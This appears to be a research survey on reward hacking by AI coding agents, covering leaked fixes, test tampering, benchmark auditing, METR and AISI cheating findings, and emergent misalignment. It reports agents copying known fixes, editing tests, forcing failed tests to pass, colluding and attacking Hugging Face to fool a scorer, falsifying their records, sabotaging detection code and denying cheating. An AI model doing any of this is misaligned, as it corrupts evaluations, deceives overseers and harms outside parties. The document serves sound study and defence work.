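| Changing the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up information about the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

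Only the two kinds of lookup had above-average pass rates. The Qwen Team interprets this as a sign that cleaning the environments had removed much of the benefit of the other behaviours. However, agents may turn to shortcuts when a task is hard, so a shortcut could help and still have a below-average pass rate. The categories also include arguably harmless behaviour. One example of tampering with tests is an agent that created a separate test file to check its own work.

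The team then built a monitor to run during training. It checks a record of everything the agent did in a rollout, including its commands, network requests and edits, against a list of suspicious patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, what the agent might have gained and how to respond. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the training procedure applies a token-level penalty, which lowers the reward for the shortcut.

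The list of patterns grows during training. At regular intervals, the team samples recent rollouts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI reviewer searches them for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list for the next round.

The Qwen Team tested the models trained with and without this monitor on three benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the rate without the monitor, then the rate with it. As before, all passes are the sum of clean passes and passes by a detected shortcut.

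| Benchmark | All passes | Clean passes | Passes by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% → 65.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% → 67.2% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% → 50.4% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% |
| Average | 68.79% → 61.09% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

On every benchmark, monitoring lowered the score a developer would ordinarily see and raised the clean pass rate. The biggest difference was on SWE-bench Verified, where more than half of the unmonitored model's passes used a shortcut.

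The unmonitored model's ordinary score stayed high even as its clean passes collapsed late in training. A developer who chose the final model by that score could have kept training and released a model that relied heavily on looking up answers.

### How much skill the cheating cost

The published averages allow a rough check on how far the 20-point gap in clean passes overstates the lost skill. The unmonitored model took a flagged shortcut on 37.8% of its attempts, and it would match the monitored model's clean pass rate if it could have solved about 54% of those attempts honestly. It passed about 65% of the attempts where it took no shortcut. If it could have done as well on the shortcut attempts, it would have lost no skill.

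The attempts with shortcuts probably involved harder tasks, so 65% is likely too optimistic. On SWE-bench Pro, the hardest of the three benchmarks, the unmonitored model passed only 48% of the attempts in which it took no shortcuts, and it would have needed to pass 55% of the rest to catch up. This suggests a real but modest loss of skill on that benchmark. Together, the figures are compatible with anything from no loss of skill to a large one.

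The experiment does show that the later training rewarded the wrong behaviour. A model that has learned to search for published fixes may waste effort looking for one when a customer's bug is new, though it may still solve the bug. Elsewhere in the same paper, the Qwen Team turned off the network while testing models on building whole software projects, but it didn't report such a test for this pair.

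### Closing leaks before training

Developers usually start by cleaning the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* describes deleting all history after the point where the task begins. Xiaomi also removes build logs, leftover patches and compiled files, because building the project with the fix in place can leave traces of the solution.

*AuraForge* goes further and removes the whole history. Its developers first tried hiding only the changes that contained the answer, but a feature usually develops over many changes by different people, and agents continued to exploit the remaining changes. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes disabling the version-control tools during training and hiding the history. These methods are simpler and safer than selective deletion. However, programmers use a project's history to learn why the code was written as it was, and an agent trained this way gets no practice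 at that.

Cleaning the history can also break a project. Some programs get their version number from tags in their history, so *One to More, More to One* (2026) recommends keeping tags from before the task and deleting later ones. Its procedure discards the attempt if the cleaning fails. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hide the history while the agent works and restore it if the tests need it.

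Developers also need to protect the tests, because an agent can otherwise weaken them or interfere with the result. Zarov and colleagues found a test program that read the reward from a file the agent could write to. Zhang and colleagues isolate the test files and restore the originals before scoring. *One to More, More to One* keeps the tests out of the environment until the agent has finished, then runs them on its changes in a fresh copy of the project. The main drawback of a fresh copy is the extra computing and set-up time for each attempt.

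Network access is harder to deal with, as Poolside found. Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from OpenSWE, but in 24 of 66 sessions they audited, agents downloaded the project or the original fix from GitHub. Xiaomi isolates the environment from the network and keeps local copies of the outside software needed to rebuild the project. Du and colleagues package everything the tests need in advance and control network access from a separate program that the agent can't change. These measures block the online routes to the fix, but someone has to prepare every component beforehand, and the agent gets less practice at finding documentation or choosing a library.

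An agent can still learn a good deal in a protected environment. Du and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with their defences in place, and its scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 6 to 9 points, depending on the agent software. They did not train a second model without the defences, so the increase doesn't measure what the defences added.

Xiaomi also tests its defences before training by running an AI agent solely to find ways to cheat. The developers gave it examples of earlier hacks, and it found many routes that they hadn't seen during training and that their cleaning had missed. They fixed these and ran the agent again, repeating the process as it exposed more weaknesses, until it could no longer cheat in any environment. This catches problems before they can affect the model, but it requires several rounds of computing and repair, and a different or more capable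 agent might still find another route.

### Tasks that an honest solution can't pass

Some tasks are broken in ways that security measures can't fix. The Qwen Team found one whose instructions were just "do-while loop", but whose tests also required several features the instructions never mentioned. Another referred to comments in a private chat channel. A third asked for code to delete a dataset, but its test required a message containing a spelling mistake from the original program.

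Broken tasks waste compute because good solutions fail the tests. They may also encourage cheating. When a test requires a spelling mistake from the original fix, an agent is unlikely to pass unless it finds that fix.

To remove such tasks, the Qwen Team built a quality judge, an AI agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It judges whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instructions specify. The team compared its answers with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The version that was best at checking the tests scored 81% on that task and 91% on judging clarity.

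That version of the judge also received examples and the original fix, and its verdict was the majority of three votes. It needed 27 turns on average, and a collection of 100,000 tasks would require 300,000 judgements, so judging a large collection takes a lot of computing. A judge that is wrong fairly often will also discard some good tasks and keep some bad ones.

Filtering with the judge still helped. Qwen-Turbo scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro when it trained on the filtered tasks, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be badly specified. Developers who assume these tasks are just hard may use a lot of compute on problems with no fair solution.

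### Catching shortcuts during training

Developers also have to monitor the training run, however carefully they prepare the environments. The Qwen monitor lowers the reward for specific behaviour within an attempt. Xiaomi's grader instead reviews all attempts at a task together and sets the reward to zero for any that it confirms used a leaked answer. The training procedure then recalculates the group's average, so legitimate solutions get more reinforcement. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final training of both versions of MiMo-V2.6.

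The share of confirmed hacks depends on what the grader can detect. Poolside has also been building AI judges. In early experiments these work well on specific kinds of hack, but Adams and colleagues point out that they catch only the kinds people already know about. To find new ones, Poolside has people and AI agents read samples of rollouts. It has also improved its records of network requests and its reviewers' tools, and says that even simple improvements made problems much easier to find.

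All this adds work to every training run. A second model has to read long records of what the agent did, and people have to check that model's judgements and update its instructions. If the monitor wrongly penalises an agent for reading old changes to understand a piece of code, training will discourage a useful habit. Xiaomi requires the grader to confirm that the agent depended on a leaked answer, which should reduce such mistakes but may let subtler hacks through.

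### Labour and price

Developers rarely publish how many hours they spend on these repairs. Some of the best evidence comes from Barber and Denain's interviews with people who build and buy training environments. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. The founder of one environment company said checking for it takes "many many iterations".

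Several interviewees also said that maintaining quality was the hard part of expanding. Finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work, and one founder said this kept the company from earning more. Poor quality can therefore limit the supply of training tasks. Reward hacking is only part of that problem, since buyers also have to make sure that tasks have the right difficulty and that contractors aren't just having a language model write them.

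A particularly complex software task can cost $20,000, though most tasks cost a tenth of that or less. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive use of an environment costs roughly four to five times as much. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, but this is small beside the cost of compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

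Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that each task uses $2,400 of compute. It assumes 64 attempts at each task per training run, 500,000 tokens per attempt, and a price of $15 per million tokens. Each task then costs $480 in one run and $2,400 over five. The 500,000-token figure was a projection for the near future. Mechanize also sells training tasks, so it has an interest in persuading developers to pay for better ones.

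On those assumptions, the 519 leaky MiMo tasks would use about $1.2 million of compute over their lifetimes. Only part of that would be wasted, because many attempts wouldn't find the leak. But a script that cleans the histories should cost far less, so fixing a known leak is clearly worthwhile. Repeatedly searching for leaks that nobody has noticed yet is probably the larger expense.

*MACO-RL* gives a rare record of training steps lost to a weak grader. On the office tasks, an AI judge was too lenient towards agents that kept making invalid tool calls. It gave one attempt full marks even though the system had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. Two training steps later, every office attempt in the batch contained rejected calls, and rewards soon collapsed.

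Zhang and colleagues had to roll the model back three times, from step 97 to step 70, from 146 to 130, and from 187 to 170. After each collapse they made the rules stricter, until eventually any invalid call ended the attempt with no reward. Training then remained stable to step 270. They had discarded 60 of the 330 steps they ran, or 18%. Because each step combined office and coding tasks, they also lost the coding practice in those steps.

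## When cheating makes capability hard to measure

AI developers rarely know in advance which changes will improve a model. They try new data and training methods, compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and keep whatever scores best on benchmarks. Suppose one change makes a model better at fixing bugs and adds 2 points to its score, while another only makes it better at finding published fixes and adds 5. A developer who trusts the score will choose the second change, and later experiments will build on it.

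OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) warns that flawed tests can distort research priorities and the case for a model's safety. OpenAI uses test results to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Looking up fixes on SWE-bench Pro

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by Cursor in June 2026, Jain describes the company's audit of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on its "Max" effort setting. An AI auditor saw each task and everything the model did, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

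In 57% of all attempts, the model found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's stored history. Sometimes an agent could tell from the environment that a fix existed. On a task from a 2019 bug report, an agent couldn't reproduce the bug because the test machine had a newer version of the program. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution.

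Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. It removed each project's history until scoring and blocked the network, except for the package registries agents needed to install software. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The sealed score suggests that Opus could solve many more tasks by itself than the roughly one third that the 63% figure might imply. Opus passed about 55% of all tasks by retrieving the fix (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell only 14 points when Cursor closed off the answers. If the auditor was right and sealing affected only those tasks, Opus could solve roughly three quarters of them without the fix.

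### How much of the improvement remained

Cursor also ran 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table gives six of them.

| Model and effort setting | Standard environment | Sealed environment | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
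| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, both at maximum effort, the score rose by 14.8 points in the standard environment but only 6.0 in the sealed one. About 60% of the apparent gain disappeared when the answers were sealed off. The failure rate fell by nearly two thirds in the standard environment and by a quarter in the sealed one.

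The leaks also distorted other comparisons. Raising Opus 4.8 from low to maximum effort appeared to add 11.7 points, but it added 7.7 in the sealed environment. When Cursor sealed the environment, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th place to 8th, and Composer 2.5 dropped from 9th to last.

The sealed scores aren't a perfect measure of skill either. Blocking the web also stops an agent from reading documentation, which programmers do all the time. If Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.6 at using documentation, some of the 9.1 points it lost reflected real skill, and 6.0 points understates the improvement. On the other hand, Cursor left the package registries open, and Poolside had caught agents searching those for solutions. The results also depend on the prompt, since agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

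Cursor has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells a model that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's and recommends its own private benchmark as an alternative. Still, Jain reports a result that goes against that interest, which is that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap in the study on SWE-bench Pro.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui ran nine models on 20 hard tasks from a private collection, with no network access and no later history to find. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, but Opus 4.8 did not. Gui concludes that Anthropic has fixed the problem in its recent models. Cursor's audit casts doubt on this, because the same model looked up fixes in more than half of its attempts there. More likely, Opus 4.8 takes an answer from the open web when it can but doesn't search an isolated machine for one, though the two studies also used different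 tasks and agent software.

Sealing an environment can itself distort the measurement, because a model that spends its limited time looking for an existing fix may score lower than if it had started on the problem directly. In one of Gui's examples, a model tried to download newer code for a video decoder, confirmed that the connection was dead, and searched the project for later changes before working out the fix by analysis.

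### Broken tests and memorised answers

A benchmark can give the wrong score even if no model cheats and the environment is sealed. A test may reject correct work, or a model may reproduce an answer from its training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for both reasons. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were holding it back. It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly of two kinds:

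- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the original fix. One required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time. Some of the apparent slowdown may therefore have occurred because models had few solvable tasks left.

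Faulty tests also make memory more valuable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that setting, so it included it. An equally skilled model that hadn't seen the later version would probably have failed.

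OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and then audited that too. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Verdent, a coding-tool vendor, dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. It also describes a task whose instructions specified one space at the start of a line but whose test required two.

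Most of these faults make a model look worse than it is, but some make it look better because the tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Insufficient testing was the human reviewers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI reviewers' most common complaint for 4.1%.

These findings make Opus 4.8's ordinary score of 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro look suspicious even without Cursor's audit. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, mostly in ways that fail good solutions, a model that doesn't cheat should be unlikely to score that far above 70%. Weak tests and lucky guesses could explain part of the excess. Copying the original fixes would easily explain the excess, since they pass even unfair tests.

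### Repairing benchmarks and catching hacks

In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of leaks and broken tasks separately. They ran seven models on the original benchmark, then with the leaks closed, and then with 102 of the tasks corrected as well. Most of the corrections (75) loosened tests that accepted only solutions implemented the same way as the original fix. Daniel Vaughan's summary of the paper gives results for two of the models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

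| Version of the benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.8% | 50.0% |
| Leaks closed | 57.3% | 49.1% |
| Leaks closed, tasks corrected | 59.5% | 49.9% |

Closing the leaks changed GLM-5.2's score about ten times as much as correcting the tasks did. Its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrank from 29 points to less than 10. A customer who relied on the original scores to choose between the two models would have expected a far bigger difference than they were likely to see in their own projects.

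The corrected benchmark probably still contains faults. Zheng and colleagues started from 119 reported problems, whereas OpenAI screened every task and found about twice as many broken ones. The two teams may also have used different criteria for calling a task broken.

Closing leaks doesn't help when the shortcut is in the submitted code itself. GSO, a benchmark by Shetty, Jain and others, asks models to make real software run faster. A model passes a task if the software still works and the speed-up is at least 95% of what a human expert achieved. Some models deleted features, tuned the code to the test inputs, or stored the results of earlier calls so that repeated tests ran instantly.

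Shetty and Jain (2025) built a detector for these hacks. When a model's code passes the tests, the detector assembles a file containing the tests, the expert's code, the model's code and a short guide to what counts as gaming. GPT-5 reads the file several times, each time independently classifying the code as a hack or not. The detector uses the majority verdict, with the share of votes for it as a confidence score.

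Shetty and Jain ran the detector on all attempts by several recent models, including attempts that had failed the tests. On average, 30% of a model's attempts were hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so the tests had caught only about two in five hacks. The speed requirement then removed many of the rest, because crude tricks rarely match an expert's speed-up, so the effect on the leaderboard was smaller than 18 percentage points. The researchers tuned the system by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand, which is a good way to reduce false alarms but less useful for finding hacks that the detector misses.

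Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four agent benchmarks on which it gave scores could be hacked through leaked history or web searches. The company removed the leaked history and sent its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It then checked its final results with a hack judge and by hand, and found no significant hacking.

How much a shortcut can add to a score varies by benchmark. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define the "mislead gap" as

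G = score with the exploit − score by the intended route.

In paired comparisons, the researchers measured gaps of 0.45 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, between agents' scores with the exploit and their scores by the intended route. A gap of 1.00 means that an agent got full marks with the exploit and would have scored nothing without it. The researchers also audited 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. In the two benchmarks they single out, they found exposed answers or reward hacking in about two thirds of the records or tasks. The gaps in the paired comparisons are much larger than the 14 points Opus lost, probably because an ordinary benchmark score mixes honest and hacked attempts, and because models can solve many of the hacked tasks without cheating.

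### Time horizons

Cheating causes even more trouble when an evaluator has to extrapolate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

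1. METR pays experts to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful experts' times.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. Automatic searches and human readers flag attempts that may involve cheating. Several reviewers then decide whether to change their scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the point where it crosses 50%.

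The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which means it has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 2 hours and k at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks.

METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable because it has so few tasks that long. According to The Decoder, five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so six attempts at each give only 30 attempts at that length. In a simplified example, a model passes 80% of 1-hour tasks, and an evaluator draws the curve through that point and the pass rate on 30 attempts at 16-hour tasks.

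| Passes out of 30 | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 | 16 hours |
| 18 | 50 hours |
| 21 | about 1,250 hours |

Rescoring six attempts, as many as METR makes at a single task, multiplies the estimate by almost 80. METR's real fit uses many more tasks and is less sensitive to rescoring, but a few disputed attempts at long tasks can still largely determine the result.

This happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model before its release in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

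| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 by the standard method. If its cheats are counted as successes, the estimate is that it can complete tasks that would take a person nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR did not consider either result a robust measurement.

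Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it always could. Cursor's results suggest that models could honestly do some, but not all, of the tasks they cheat on, at least when they cheat by looking up bug fixes. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most. The best remedy would be to close the exploits and run the tasks again, but that would add time to an evaluation that already takes METR at least one to two weeks.

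METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it. An evaluator that relies on the trend is also likely to miss a model that departs from it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

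METR had a milder version of this problem with GPT-5.4, which it added to its time horizon page on 10 April 2026. An AI-generated news article by Smith, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, puts the estimate at 5.7 hours if cheats count as failures and about 13 hours if they count as successes. If those figures are right, the time horizon from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol doubled with cheats counted as failures and grew more than twentyfold with cheats counted as successes.

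Agents cheated in at least 16% of their apparently successful attempts at METR's tasks of 8 hours or more, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested METR's finding that time horizons grow exponentially against a different weakness, the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make a model's time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that scales every task's time by the same factor scales every model's time horizon equally, so the growth rate stays the same.

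Errors from cheating are less likely to cancel out, because models cheat at different rates. If evaluators miss more cheating in newer models, they will overestimate progress. If newer models cheat on tasks they could have done honestly, counting every cheat as a failure will make progress look too slow. These errors matter most for the latest models, because the trend rests on many more tasks for the years when time horizons were well below 16 hours. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

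### Cheating in security tests

Government evaluators face the same difficulty. To test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has them find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The rules limit which systems a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model takes a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that runs the test.

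The counts below are calculated from the rates in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), which cover five models with 475 attempts each. An AI monitor read the full record of each attempt.

| Model | Attempts with cheating, out of 475 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
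| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

These figures include both successful and failed attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating would have inflated the scores. They are also lower bounds, because the monitor misses some cases. AISI checks the records by hand before publishing any capability result and says that, to the best of its knowledge, it has not missed any successful cheats. It says this extra checking slows its work and that, in the worst case, cheating can invalidate an evaluation, as it nearly did for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

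This work is hard to avoid. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the models' written reasoning wasn't enough either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules.

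*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose. It never requires a written admission, since some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. AI reviewers read every attempt, and a person checks each exploit before it counts. The count leaves out eleven borderline cases, but the paper publishes them with the rest so other researchers can apply a stricter standard.

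### Impossible tasks and the attack on Hugging Face

The most striking case in AISI's study involved a test that AISI had set up wrongly, so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

The same combination of impossible tasks and persistent agents had much worse results at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit known weaknesses in software. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness couldn't be exploited in the way the task required, which the benchmark's developers hadn't realised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep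 apart, contacted one another. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents seem to have attacked another company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers, which they already had a way to produce. They expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the answers, and they were trying to make a cheat look legitimate. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

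The investigation took three outside researchers six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had so much material to read that they left much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The researchers found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsifications they saw were small, but evaluators depend on these records to tell an honest success from a hack.

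## Training methods that change what a model learns from cheating

Developers can fix known leaks and faulty tests, but some loopholes always get through, and reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, according to Anthropic. They therefore also try to limit what a model learns from the cheating they fail to prevent. Most of this research is about safety and mainly aims to stop a model that cheats in training from becoming dishonest or dangerous elsewhere. Few of the experiments measure whether the model also gets better at its work.

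### How cheating spread to other behaviour

In the November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks makes a model behave worse in general. They trained a pretrained model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones whose tests a model could pass without solving the task.

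The researchers told the model about three hacks instead of waiting for it to find them. In one version of the experiment, they first continued its pretraining on synthetic documents that described the hacks, and in another they described the hacks in the prompt. The model could end the test program early with a signal that means success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a settings file that makes failed tests show up as passed. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta later reused these hacks in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*.

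As expected, the model learned to hack, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) discusses one interpretation, that the training changes the character the model plays. On this view, a model that keeps cheating its users becomes more like an assistant that would do other bad things too.

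MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-style prompts, made the model behave well in chats. It still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on more complex tasks.
- Safety training on a wider variety of prompts was effective.
- Preventing the model from hacking in the first place also prevented the wider misbehaviour.
- Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though its hacking rate was above 99%.

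These results measure misbehaviour rather than programming skill. The last remedy left the model hacking almost every time, so it must have learned very little about programming from those tasks. Of the four remedies, only preventing the hacks also stops the model from practising shortcuts instead of programming.

Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broader misalignment like this. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on checkpoints from the training of its o3 model and found no misaligned behaviour. Successful hacks were rare in that part of o3's training, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

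### Inoculation prompting

The last remedy on that list is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe it in a paper of the same name, with test hacking as an example:

1. The developer picks a behaviour that the training might encourage by mistake, such as writing code that does nothing except pass the tests.
2. They add a line to the training prompts that allows or requests it, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests".
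3. They train the model as usual, without removing the examples in which it cheats.
4. They leave the line out when they test or release the model.

The usual explanation is that when a line in the prompt allows cheating, a model that cheats is following instructions. Suppose the prompt has no such line, a user asks for working code, and the model is rewarded for cheating. The update makes cheating more likely, but it may also make the model more willing to ignore what users want. With the line included, the update is less likely to change how the model treats people in general.

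A related explanation is that the added line leaves the model less to learn. When a model learns by copying examples, training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example. If a model would write a certain cheat 1% of the time, −log p is 4.6. If the added line raises the probability to 50%, −log p is 0.7, so training needs to change the model's underlying tendencies less. This argument applies less neatly to reinforcement learning, where the size of an update also depends on the reward. Rogero writes that the reasons inoculation works are poorly understood.

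There is some evidence that the method preserves capability. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues tested it in four settings, all using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy worked examples. They report that the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour while keeping the desired capabilities.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case for inoculation. A worked example can contain a useful skill alongside a bad habit, and inoculation may help the model learn the skill without the habit. But if a model passes a test by ending it early, that attempt contains no solution to learn from. A line inviting the model to cheat could also make it find the shortcut sooner and practise the real task less. Rogero says this is partly offset because developers can see where their environments are open to hacking and then repair them.

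### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A model that behaves well after one of these remedies may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned models on examples known to cause emergent misalignment, such as insecure code given to users who hadn't asked for it, and applied a remedy. They then asked the models eight unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, and repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training data.

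The table gives the share of misaligned answers for three remedies. In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. In the third, it was a note that the answer was for a class.

| Remedy | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
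| Have the user request insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

Later training on harmless chats worked best here, though it didn't fully remove the problem. The results also varied by model. GPT-4o was given the same teaching requests as GPT-4.1, but only 0.3% of its answers with the cue were misaligned.

Inoculation had similar gaps. In one experiment, the training data included 90 harmless-looking answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format those examples used, a model trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with a line telling them to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of these said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time without the line, but close to 100% of the time with it. Even telling them never to adopt an unexpected character often brought the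 answer back.

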